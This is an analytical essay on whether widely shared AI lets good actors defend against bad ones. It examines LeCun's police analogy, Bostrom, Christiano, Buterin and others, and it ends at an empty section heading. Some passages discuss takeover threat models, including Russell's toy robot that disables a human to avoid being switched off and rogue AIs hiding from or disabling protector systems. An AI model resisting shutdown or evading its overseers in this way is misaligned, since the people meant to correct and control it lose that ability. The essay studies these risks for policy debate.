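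Three weeks after the launch, the people running OpenAI already regarded full openness as temporary. Sutskever's reading of "open" also removed most of the basis for the good-AI argument. Someone who receives a cheap medicine discovered by AI has benefited from AI, but has no AI to stop a bad one. Renting out access to AI would preserve more of the original idea, but the renters would all depend on one company and perhaps one model.

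### Bostrom on the closer race

Bostrom examined the policy in much more detail in a 2017 paper. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. He expected the short-term effects to be mostly good, since code costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use existing methods. He found the effects over the following years harder to judge. Companies forced to share might invest less in research, but a single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed progress slightly.

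His main long-term worry was that openness would make the race to build superintelligent AI closer. When every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Suppose an AI is finished except for six months of safety work, which nobody could have done earlier because it depends on the details of the system. A developer with a year's lead can stop and do the work, but one with a month's lead could do so only by letting a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

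Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI had become a close competitor to DeepMind, which gave DeepMind less room for caution, and that OpenAI's published research could help create more competitors who cared less about safety.

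Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness would usually make it harder for a small group to monopolize AI, but he described a case in which openness makes it easier. Suppose building the AI takes k ideas, and a lone researcher has a probability p of finding each one, while a large group has a higher probability q. If everyone works in secret, each side must find all k ideas, and the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. If p is 10%, q is about 65% for a group of ten such researchers, so for five ideas the group's advantage is more than 10,000 to 1. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the advantage falls to about 6.5 to 1. A small group then has a real chance of winning, provided it already has enough computing power. If computing power is scarce, openness favors whoever can pay for more computing power.

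Bostrom also considered the claim that many AIs under human control would contain one that escaped, and found it "quite problematic". Openness encourages developers to build AIs from the same template, so the AIs might all have the same flaw. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them. Even if the AIs balanced one another for a while, one might make a breakthrough and end the balance. The claim is stronger if the AIs have different goals, compete for human customers as companies do, and cannot take over even by joining together. Bostrom doubted that these conditions would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AIs, a requirement much like Brin's for referees.

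Openness had one clear advantage for safety. It let outside researchers study the systems, and they might be less prone to wishful thinking than the people building them. Bostrom thought developers should share safety techniques in any case, as long as this did not reveal too much else.

He saw the appeal of starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had privately proposed. Research published long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness might do little to make the race closer. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing its results, so its rivals still have reason to race and the public has no guarantee against the monopoly that openness was supposed to prevent.

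### The retreat, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI announced the change in its April 2018 Charter, saying it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

The first prominent test was GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of the full size and withheld the larger ones, saying people might use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI meant the delay to give other people time to prepare, which is a different kind of protection from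 giving everyone the model at once.

OpenAI also had financial reasons to drop the plan. OpenAI (2024) says it concluded in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than it could raise as a nonprofit. By its account, Musk agreed that it needed a for-profit company but wanted majority ownership and control, then proposed merging it into Tesla, and left in February 2018. According to its timeline of the dispute, OpenAI launched its for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a paid service. The first reason it gave for not open-sourcing the technology was that sales would help pay for its research. It also said that a service made misuse easier to stop.

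When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would not disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that month that the earlier openness had been a mistake. The 2016 email gave the safety reason a year before OpenAI worked out how much money it needed, so OpenAI did not invent that reason later to excuse its business. But once secrecy also became profitable, outsiders could no longer easily tell which reason was decisive.

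Musk continued to defend a world with many AIs. When he introduced xAI, his own AI company, in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him warning against a "unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". In 2024 he sued OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI responded by publishing the Sutskever email. Musk's "Yup" badly weakens his objection to the secrecy, but not his objection to turning a nonprofit into a business. At the trial in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. None of these remedies would by itself have made any of OpenAI's models open.

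OpenAI partly returned to openness in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two models that were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI also signed the 2026 open letter in favor of open weights, but it kept its most capable models closed. People who downloaded gpt-oss therefore lacked the rough equality with the strongest AI that Altman and Brockman had once counted on to contain a bad actor.

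## LeCun's comparison with police and armies

In February 2016, a month after OpenAI's leaders privately agreed to become less open over time, Yann LeCun posted on Facebook his own answer to the fear of an AI takeover. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints the post, which LeCun labeled as not really serious. LeCun has kept returning to its central idea, and by 2024 he had turned it into the comparison with police and armies that he gave TIME.

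The comparison combines three claims. LeCun thinks that an AI will not try to dominate people unless somebody designs it to, and that a machine built only to stop another AI will defeat it. He also expects society to deploy such machines as it deploys police. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a criminal can still do great harm with an AI that has no drive to dominate, and a superior defensive machine protects people only if somebody builds it.

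### A specialist against a general AI

In his 2016 post, LeCun began by noting that machines already beat people at narrow tasks. A $30 toy could win at chess, but nobody knew how to build an AI with general intelligence. If somebody built a malevolent one, he wrote, people would only need a narrow AI whose sole purpose was to destroy it. Given the same computing resources, he argued, the narrow AI would win because it could use all of them to fight, while its enemy would also need some for taking over the world.

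Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted the label at face value and did not address this part. He objected to the word "malevolent" because the people LeCun was answering were worried about misalignment, which requires no malice. Muehlhauser quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system optimizing only a few things will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care about but forgot to mention.

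LeCun repeated the claim in 2019, this time without the label, in a Facebook discussion that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He wrote that a machine designed solely to neutralize an evil superintelligent one "will win every time", because specialized machines always beat general ones. He again assumed that both sides had similar computing resources.

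The chess example supports this less than it seems to. A chess program has a narrow purpose and needs only narrow skills, because the rules limit what its opponent can do. A machine hunting a rogue AI would also have a narrow purpose, but it would need broad skills, because its opponent could hide copies of itself, bribe a person or break into the hunter's computers. A general AI that can write software can also make specialized programs, including one that only detects the hunter.

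The argument about divided resources is better, but it depends on a number nobody knows. Suppose the general AI spends a share s of its computing power on protecting itself, and the hunter needs k units of computing power to overcome each unit of protection. If both have the same total computing power, the hunter wins only if ks is less than 1. If the general AI spends a fifth of its computing power on protection, the hunter wins when k is 3 and loses when k is 10. LeCun gave a reason to think destruction takes few resources, noting that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. That is true, but it applies equally to a crude attacker facing a sophisticated defender.

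### Whether an AI would want to dominate

The 2019 discussion began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. Orangutans are intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador reasoned that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, and that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

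Russell replied with a toy model. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A human may switch it off first, with probability p, but the robot has a button that disables the human. Its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button however small p is, even though it has no survival instinct or wish for power.

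LeCun answered that only a very stupid designer would leave out the safeguards. He is right within the model, because its world is so small that the designer knows every harmful thing the robot can do. If the designer adds a penalty c for disabling the human, pressing the button is worth 1 − c, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever c is larger than p. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that the real world has too many caveats for anyone to write down.

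LeCun expected designers to add the missing safeguards as problems appeared. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports LeCun's view that people can correct a bad objective, but also Russell's view that competent people can choose one. Facebook's system did nothing to prevent the correction, however, while Russell's coffee robot would have a reason to do so.

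LeCun and Zador are probably right that intelligence alone brings no wish to dominate. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on such a wish, so they also needed a way to stop an AI that became dangerous without wanting to dominate. Zador suggested "protector robots" that would care only about preventing other robots from killing humans, and would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell called this "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and might be misaligned themselves. LeCun replied that the defensive AIs would be like police rather than soldiers, with jurisdiction over AI systems, not humans.

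### From specialization to numbers

In June 2023, before debating Bengio and others on whether AI threatens human existence, LeCun gave The Hub (2023) a different explanation of why the defenders would win. He said that if bad actors had powerful AI, the good people, who were more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI. In 2016 and 2019 he had assumed equal resources and attributed the defenders' advantage to specialization.

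LeCun's practical example was content moderation, where social networks use AI on a huge scale to find and remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He had used the same example that May in a debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, saying that in this case AI was "the solution" (Grallet and Pons, 2023, *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence*). This is evidence that AI can defend against harmful uses of technology, but a social network is an unusually easy place to do it. Meta owns the servers and can inspect or delete any post, while nobody has those powers over a downloaded model running on a stranger's computer.

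That autumn LeCun addressed a post to Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he called their doomsday scenarios "preposterous" and said the real disaster would be a few companies taking control of AI. He now defended openness mainly as protection against those companies, and used the good-AI argument to answer anyone who raised misuse.

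### The exchange with TIME

Billy Perrigo interviewed LeCun for TIME on January 26, 2024. Perrigo wrote afterward that he was agnostic about whether AI might end humanity. But he expected strange results once companies trained systems with 10 or 100 times more computing power, and he wanted to test LeCun's confidence.

Perrigo asked why LeCun found the idea of an existential threat preposterous. LeCun said that intelligent systems do not automatically want control, and that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. Perrigo pointed out that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. LeCun said the urge had nothing to do with intelligence, and Perrigo answered that it did have something to do with domination. LeCun brought up orangutans, which have no need to dominate anyone. Perrigo said that was why humans, not orangutans, were the dominant species. LeCun returned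 to his view that AI systems would be subservient to people, and added that nobody would buy one built to dominate.

Perrigo then asked what would happen if a human with the urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. LeCun said that smarter, good AIs would take it down, the way police or armies would. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which they would not have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun, and that many people there have extremely powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly on force.

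Perrigo asked, "And that's going well?" LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger to the lives of North Americans than AI. He added that people could imagine all kinds of catastrophes, but the question was whether there was a way for AI to go right.

LeCun's answer about guns is partly correct. The sociologist Max Weber described the state as having a monopoly on *legitimate* force, and that monopoly can survive when private citizens own weapons. American police can still arrest an armed criminal because they can send more officers than one gunman can resist. They therefore need superior force as well as legal authority, and open-source AI threatens that superiority. If the best models are open, the criminal has the same model as the police, who must then win through more computing power, money or people. If the police keep a better model for themselves, the public is relying on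 a closed model for protection.

The gun comparison also assumes that the harm from each attack is limited. A gunman can kill only so many people before the police arrive, and American society continues to function despite continuing gun deaths. The comparison offers some reassurance if a misused AI would do damage on a similar scale, but not if a single successful attack could kill millions.

### What an AI police force would lack

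Police need to identify suspects as well as overpower them. Usually somebody reports a crime, and officers look for a single person who can be recognized. An AI can run as many copies on rented or stolen computers, and someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no record with its developer. A defender may notice nothing until the attack begins.

The police comparison fits closed AI better than the open AI LeCun was defending, because a closed developer knows its customers. In 2023, LeCun told the Senate Intelligence Committee that opening current tools would help the United States develop AI faster than its adversaries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside him, agreed that openness helps a technology spread but was less convinced that it was the best way to reduce harm from powerful models. Ding pointed out that a company offering a model only through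 its own service can set rules for its use, and that OpenAI already kept developers in China from using ChatGPT.

Police also need jurisdiction. LeCun's 2019 rule that AI police would have authority over AI systems but not over humans is hard to apply, because every AI runs on somebody's computer. To stop an AI, a defender must persuade the computer's owner, get a court order or break in. Court orders often have no effect across borders, and a private citizen whose AI breaks into other people's computers may be committing a crime, even with a good motive. If a criminal was directing the AI, somebody must arrest the criminal too, or they can start another copy. LeCun added armies to the comparison in 2024, after rejecting the comparison with armies in 2019. Armies do operate abroad, but attacking computers in another country risks starting a war.

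Finally, police prevent many crimes because people fear punishment. That fear would keep most people from misusing AI if investigators could trace an attack, but it would not stop everyone. Bengio argues that if a recipe for a rogue AI became generally accessible, one or a few genocidal people would be enough to build one. A rogue AI itself would not fear prison, but Zador thought it might hold back if killing humans would bring retaliation. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Russell's robot has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it from fetching coffee. But the same reason might lead a rogue AI to hide from the protectors or disable them before they could act.

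AI police are still possible. Governments could require the owners of large data centers to identify their customers, and could sign treaties that let investigators act across borders. But somebody has to set these things up, and LeCun tends to talk as if they will exist without that work. *Munk AI debate*, an essay on the June 2023 debate, compares the danger to fire. Fires rarely spread through whole cities because fire departments and building codes stop them, so an outside observer may conclude that such fires are not much of a problem, but the fire chief has to think about them constantly. The essay adds that good AIs cannot stop bad ones if nobody has worked out how to make a powerful AI good.

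### The spam filter

A defender of LeCun could drop the police comparison and rely on the comparison with spam filters that he made on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, soon after the TIME interview. He still spoke of "my smart AI police against your rogue AI", but in his example the defense comes from voters' own AI assistants. A hostile government builds an AI to manipulate American voters, but it can't reach them directly because each voter's assistant handles everything that arrives from the digital world. The assistant is at least as smart as the hostile AI, recognizes its message as propaganda and treats it as spam.

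This example avoids most of the problems with the police comparison, including Perrigo's objection. The assistant doesn't have to identify the sender or have any authority over them, and since it uses no force, it doesn't need a monopoly on force. It also works against a sender who can't be deterred. The example also gives people a reason to want a variety of assistants that they can inspect and adapt, because if everyone used one company's assistant, that company could let its own propaganda through.

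LeCun also expected the assistants to be good enough because, he said, breakthroughs in AI spread very quickly. Employees change companies, and knowing that something is possible encourages others to do it. By his account, other researchers reproduced the Go program AlphaGo within three months, without especially detailed information. An attacker would therefore seldom have a much better AI than the people it was trying to fool. Engineers would correct safeguards that failed, just as they had worked for decades to make jet engines reliable.

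The weakness is that a filter stops only what has to pass through it. It can block a fraudulent message, but it can't stop somebody from growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory. It will also miss some attacks. If a million fraudulent messages each have a 0.1% chance of getting through, about a thousand will reach people, which society can tolerate. Engineers could likewise learn from jet engine failures because no single failure was a disaster for everyone. Bengio had made a similar point in the 2019 discussion, warning that as systems become more powerful, mistakes become more serious and there is less time to react.

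### The 2026 keynote

LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded the company AMI Labs to develop a different kind of AI. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that talk of restricting publications at Meta contributed to his departure. LeCun gave a keynote at United Nations headquarters in New York on June 23, 2026, according to Richardson's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026).

The keynote was mainly about sovereignty and cultural diversity. LeCun extended the cultural argument he had given TIME, saying that no country should have to rely on biased systems from a handful of American and Chinese companies. He promoted Project Tapestry, in which participants around the world would train one open model together, keeping their own data and exchanging only the model's weights. Anyone could then adapt the model to a particular language or purpose. The resulting assistants might differ widely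 on the surface, but a flaw in the shared model could remain in all of them, which would weaken the spam-filter defense.

LeCun called the dangers of cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "widely overstated" and compared restricting AI to limiting the printing press in the 15th century. The automatic transcript published by the United Nations has no mention of police or armies in his speech. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) gives a tidier transcript that closely matches it. The two differ on whether he said "can" or "can't" about controlling what printing spreads, and "can't" makes better sense.

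LeCun had long used the printing press as an example. In the 2023 debate he told Harari that the Ottoman Empire had fallen behind after it prohibited printing. He also accepted that printing had torn European society apart over religion before it helped bring about the Enlightenment. Harari answered that the press had not been powerful enough to destroy humanity and could not write books by itself. The comparison with printing is strongest if AI mainly spreads knowledge that people could already find. LeCun described language models that way in New York, except in mathematics and coding, where he said they could invent new things "a little bit". He understated what they could do in those fields, and the exception for coding is awkward for his argument because computer attacks depend on code.

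LeCun's case about sovereignty did not depend on good AIs defeating bad ones, but he returned to that idea minutes later, when Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, asked him how countries could keep sight of the risks without giving up openness. LeCun brought up developers who withhold a new model because it can break into secure systems. He said the same model can find the weaknesses in your own systems so that you can fix them. He added that the good guys were "certainly" faster, smarter and more numerous, and that systems like these carried "their own antidotes".

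In this version, one general model served both attackers and defenders, replacing the specialized defender of 2016. The defenders' advantage came from who they were and how quickly they worked. If the developer published the model, attackers could start looking for the same weaknesses that day, so LeCun's antidote would protect only the people who repaired their systems first.

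## Whether having more resources is enough

LeCun told his audience at the United Nations that the good guys were more numerous. But the second premise of the good-AI argument is about who holds the capable AI, and having more good people doesn't establish that. Holding it may not be enough either, since a bank's computing power doesn't make it safer until the bank uses some of it for defense.

### Big institutions and decent people

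Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a version of the argument based on computing power in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published in July 2024 alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 models. He wrote that as long as everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less. Like LeCun, he gave the example of social networks, where Meta's large AI systems catch people who use smaller ones.

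Suppose a criminal can afford to run 100 copies of a model and a bank can afford to run 10,000 copies of the same model. The bank has a 100-to-1 advantage, which the criminal could overcome only with a much better model or an attack that needs few resources. Zuckerberg made a different argument about China, which has plenty of computing power of its own. He argued that spies would steal closed models anyway, and that the United States should rely on an open ecosystem and close cooperation between its companies and government.

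Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, based his argument on people's decency instead. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed licensing the most powerful models. Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who wants to rule out misuse would therefore have to deny people direct access to the model and let them use only a restricted service.

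The full model is much more useful than the service, so people who want power will try to get it. Some will train their own, which Howard thought cost about $100 million, and others will bribe or blackmail somebody for a copy. The people with full access are then the rich and the unscrupulous. If everyone has access, the users are a cross-section of society, and "most people are not Bad Guys".

If 10,000 organizations have a model and 100 of them are malicious, 99% of its holders mean well. If the law instead restricts the model to 10 careful companies and 20 of the malicious organizations steal it, two thirds of its holders are malicious. Howard is right that restriction can increase the proportion of malicious holders, but in this example it also reduces their number from 100 to 20. Whether the proportion or the number matters more depends on whether the well-meaning holders can stop an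 attack.

Howard's historical evidence is the Enlightenment, which eventually brought education and the vote to people whom elites had considered unfit for them. Education is a fair comparison, but voting is a poor one. The majority decides an election, so a malicious voter usually achieves nothing, whereas a malicious user of an AI model doesn't need majority support to cause harm.

### Defenders who own the systems

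The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a narrower case about computer attacks in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and have "far more GPUs", the chips that run AI. In his account, defenders also control the software and networks under attack, so they can search a program for flaws before releasing it.

Saxe adds that AI may be worth more to defenders because they are already losing. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organization with traditional methods, so it gains little from better tools. Defenders, however, have a strong reason to adopt them quickly. This is plausible for skilled attackers, but unskilled ones have a lot to gain. Saxe also points out that AI that can help with phishing and other deception has been widely available for a few years and hasn't revolutionized attackers'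 operations. This is somewhat reassuring, though deceiving people is a different skill from finding flaws in software.

Saxe's own list of what defenders should fix shows the trouble with the argument from resources. It includes exposed administrator pages, accounts protected only by a password, and old software with known flaws. Organizations had the money to fix many of these problems years ago, without AI, but did not. Saxe seems to accept this, since he says that what matters is who adopts the new capabilities, how they do it, and how fast.

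Most of Saxe's case also applies to closed models. He concedes that attackers can make open-weight models more useful than closed ones by removing their safety training, and that attackers avoid relying on monitored services. He therefore wants companies to make their best closed models widely available, with monitoring, to give defenders an advantage. He also wants stronger American open-weight models, but mainly because he fears that Chinese ones will otherwise run commands on the servers of liberal democracies.

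### Protection that doesn't depend on who is ahead

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, shares Howard's fear of concentrated power. The newsletter Import AI (2023) reports that in each of nine online polls he ran, which it calls extremely unscientific, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to a monopoly by any single group. Buterin noted that many people conclude from this fear that lots of companies should develop lots of AIs, so that none grows far more powerful than the others. But in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he said that such a balance could easily be unstable, because one AI might get ahead.

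Buterin's own program is d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that are better at protecting people than at harming them and that don't require handing more power to a central authority. His *d/acc* (2025) describes the aim as safety without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An air filter, for example, protects everyone in the room, regardless of who owns the most AI. If enough such technology existed, the good-AI argument would depend much less on its second premise.

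Somebody still has to develop the technology and install it in time. Buterin considers this the best objection to his program. If dangerous AI is only about five years away, he would start with legal liability, perhaps including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. This would add a lot of central control to a program of decentralization, but Buterin designed it to apply to everyone at once, which would make it hard to exempt the military.

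In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Buterin tested his ideas against the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks could stop even measles. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

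He doesn't claim that humans would win such a war cleanly, but he argues that a high chance of an attack at least partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position. He concludes that opposing open-source AI carries its own danger, since defense is unrealistic mainly when one actor is very far ahead. He adds that speeding up the most advanced AI isn't good just because the resulting model is published.

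Kokotajlo (2025), commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that opposing open source is dangerous, but he doubted that a trustworthy second-strongest AI would exist. In the scenario's worst ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the AI that people ask to install the filters may be working for the other side. Kokotajlo also questioned Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over stopping attackers. He wrote that society deals with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible.

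In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. His point was that societies rarely prepare defenses in advance, even when they could. This is a serious problem for both Saxe and Buterin. If good actors hold 90% of the world's AI but use only a hundredth of it for protection, they are defending with 0.9% of the total, slightly less than an attacker who has 1% and uses all of it.

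### Copying the other side's strategy

Paul Christiano, who defended a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky, stated the argument from resources most precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined misaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans with 1% each. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans as a whole should keep about 99%.

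The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later what to do with the influence, which matters because they don't yet know what they will want. If the AI's best move is to build factories, the humans can build factories too. The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method.

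Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and most of his essay is about how it could fail. The most important way is that alignment may be hard. The humans can copy the AI's strategy only if they have AIs that pursue influence for them as effectively as the misaligned AI does for itself. If their own AIs are unreliable, or reliable only when they perform much worse, 99% of the resources will give the humans less than 99% of the influence.

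Some of the other failures come from human weakness. People need food, clean air and a livable climate, so a war that ruins the environment harms them more than it harms a machine. An AI can also mislead people with clever messages, and people who block every message to protect themselves lose much of the information they need. In bargaining, threats work best against the side that cares more about what it might lose. A reckless AI may also take risks with everyone's survival that no sensible human would take.

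People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If good actors hold 90% of the world's resources but put only a tenth of them into future influence, while everyone else puts in everything, the good actors invest 9% of the total and the others invest 10%. Christiano regarded a difference like this as a one-time advantage for the AI that would leave the basic logic intact. In the comments, he was more worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would let the minority grow without stealing anything.

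The researcher Wei Dai objected in the comments that a person cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano answered that the user does not have to understand the strategy. Instead of telling an AI to start a car company, the user can tell it to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of that influence. That may solve the problem of copying, but it makes the user depend heavily on an AI whose plans they can't judge, so the argument still depends on whether the AI is aligned.

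### How fast a majority can disappear

The assumption implies that shares stay constant, which requires both sides' resources to grow at the same rate. Suppose good actors hold 90% of the resources, but the other side's resources grow faster by a rate of d per year. The ratio of good actors' resources to the other side's is then 9e^(−dt) after t years, and the two sides are equal after ln(9)/d years.

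| Growth gap per year (d) | Years to parity from 90% | Years to parity from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 110 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

If the majority starts with 90% of resources and d = 0.1, the minority's resources grow by about a tenth each year relative to the majority's, and the two reach parity in 22 years. At d = 1, the minority's relative resources multiply by about 2.7 each year, and parity comes in a little over two years. Starting with 99% instead of 90% raises the initial ratio from 9 to 99 but only about doubles the time to parity, and halving the growth gap would delay parity by nearly as much. Even if Howard is entirely right that bad people are rare, the majority could still be short-lived.

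Parity may also be the wrong threshold. If defenders need three times the attackers' resources to hold them off, they lose that margin after ln(3)/d years, which is 11 years at d = 0.1 and about 13 months at d = 1. But if the good side grows faster, its share rises each year. This is quite possible when the threat is ordinary crime, because the large institutions Zuckerberg describes can build more data centers than criminals can.

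### What could open a growth gap

Safety work is the most likely cause when the threat is misalignment. AI researchers call the extra time and resources needed to make an AI safe an alignment tax, and a careless developer avoids it. Kokotajlo expects it to delay a careful company by more than three months during a period of very fast progress.

The effect of a three-month safety delay depends on how often the company repeats it. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles its owner's resources. The careless side produces a generation every 12 months, and the careful side every 15 because it spends three months on safety each time. Their growth rates then differ by about 0.14 per year, and the careful side's 90% majority lasts almost 16 years. If AI speeds up research until the careless side needs only three months per generation and the careful side six, the difference rises to about 1.4 per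 year and the majority lasts 19 months. A single three-month delay, with resources doubling once a year, only reduces a 9-to-1 advantage to about 7.6 to 1.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought even a six-month lag might be fine, because both a takeover and the physical defenses against it would take years. This is a good answer if an AI needs factories and robots to become dangerous, but it is less helpful if the AI can do its damage through existing computers.

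The alignment tax may also be smaller than Kokotajlo expects, or even negative. An AI that lies about its results is a bad tool for a criminal too, so misusers need some of the same safety work as everyone else. Developers could publish their safety methods, which would make it easier for others to be careful. A law could require every developer to do safety work, although it wouldn't affect developers who break the law. The tax is most dangerous when the bad side is a misaligned AI acting for itself, because that AI doesn't have to make itself safe for humans.

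Howard identified a different cause of the gap, which is restriction itself. Better AI helps to build better AI, so people with full access to a model can improve their AI faster than people limited to a restricted service. If unscrupulous people steal full access, they gain this advantage over honest developers who have only the service. This is the strongest part of his case for openness, because publishing the model would let honest developers study and retrain it too. But it would also let malicious actors who had failed to steal the model do the same.

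Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead widens. Faster-than-exponential growth would favor a good majority that acted as one, but it could favor a bad minority if the majority were divided. If the majority were 90 separate actors with 1% each, the minority were a single project with 10%, and each actor's growth rate rose in proportion to its size, the bad project would grow ten times as fast as any good one. The good actors would have to pool their progress to keep up. Published models and research make pooling easier, but the bad project can use them too.

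### Who does the policing

In Zuckerberg's version, everyone has similar models, so large institutions beat criminals only because they have more computing power. The advantage he credits to openness therefore comes from the concentration of computing power. In the example of the bank and the criminal, a secret model twice as good would double the bank's 100-to-1 advantage, and publishing it would bring the advantage back to 100 to 1. If computing power were spread as evenly as the models, the bank would have no advantage unless it joined forces with others.

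An institution strong enough to restrain every small bad actor can also restrain small actors who have done nothing wrong. Howard warned of a feudal future in which "the most valuable commodity, compute, is owned by an elite few", and publishing models does not directly prevent that. Buterin worries that when attack is easier than defense, somebody may set themselves up as everyone's protector and then stay in power permanently.

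Advocates can answer that the model would not stay secret. Zuckerberg thought spies could easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, and Saxe thinks an attempt to stop powerful AI from spreading "just clearly won't work". If the criminal soon has an equally good model, the 200-to-1 advantage is temporary, and secrecy hurts hospitals and local governments most, because they would not steal a copy.

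They can also say that having thousands of defenders is importantly different from having one large one. Any university, bank or city government with a modest computing budget can run an open model and protect itself without an AI company's permission. This is the better answer. Openness does spread defensive ability among institutions that already have some computing power, though not to everyone. Howard hoped that ordinary people could combine their machines, and pointed out in 2023 that gamers around the world owned more computing capacity than AI developers were using. Volunteers have pooled home computers before, for projects such as the protein simulation Folding@home. But Howard admitted that such an effort would be difficult to organize, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center.

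The answer also depends on whether large companies keep publishing models close to their best. In July 2025, a year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. If Meta kept its strongest models to itself, it would have a larger advantage over criminals than the letter had promised, and the same advantage over universities, banks and city governments.

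## Why equal AI on both sides may not cancel out

If a bank and a criminal had the same AI and used it equally hard, one of them could still have a large advantage. The criminal needs to find only one flaw in the bank's security, while the bank has to check for all of them. The third premise of the good-AI argument, that defenders with comparable AI can stop attacks in time, therefore depends on the offense–defense balance, which can change as both sides' AI improves.

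### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

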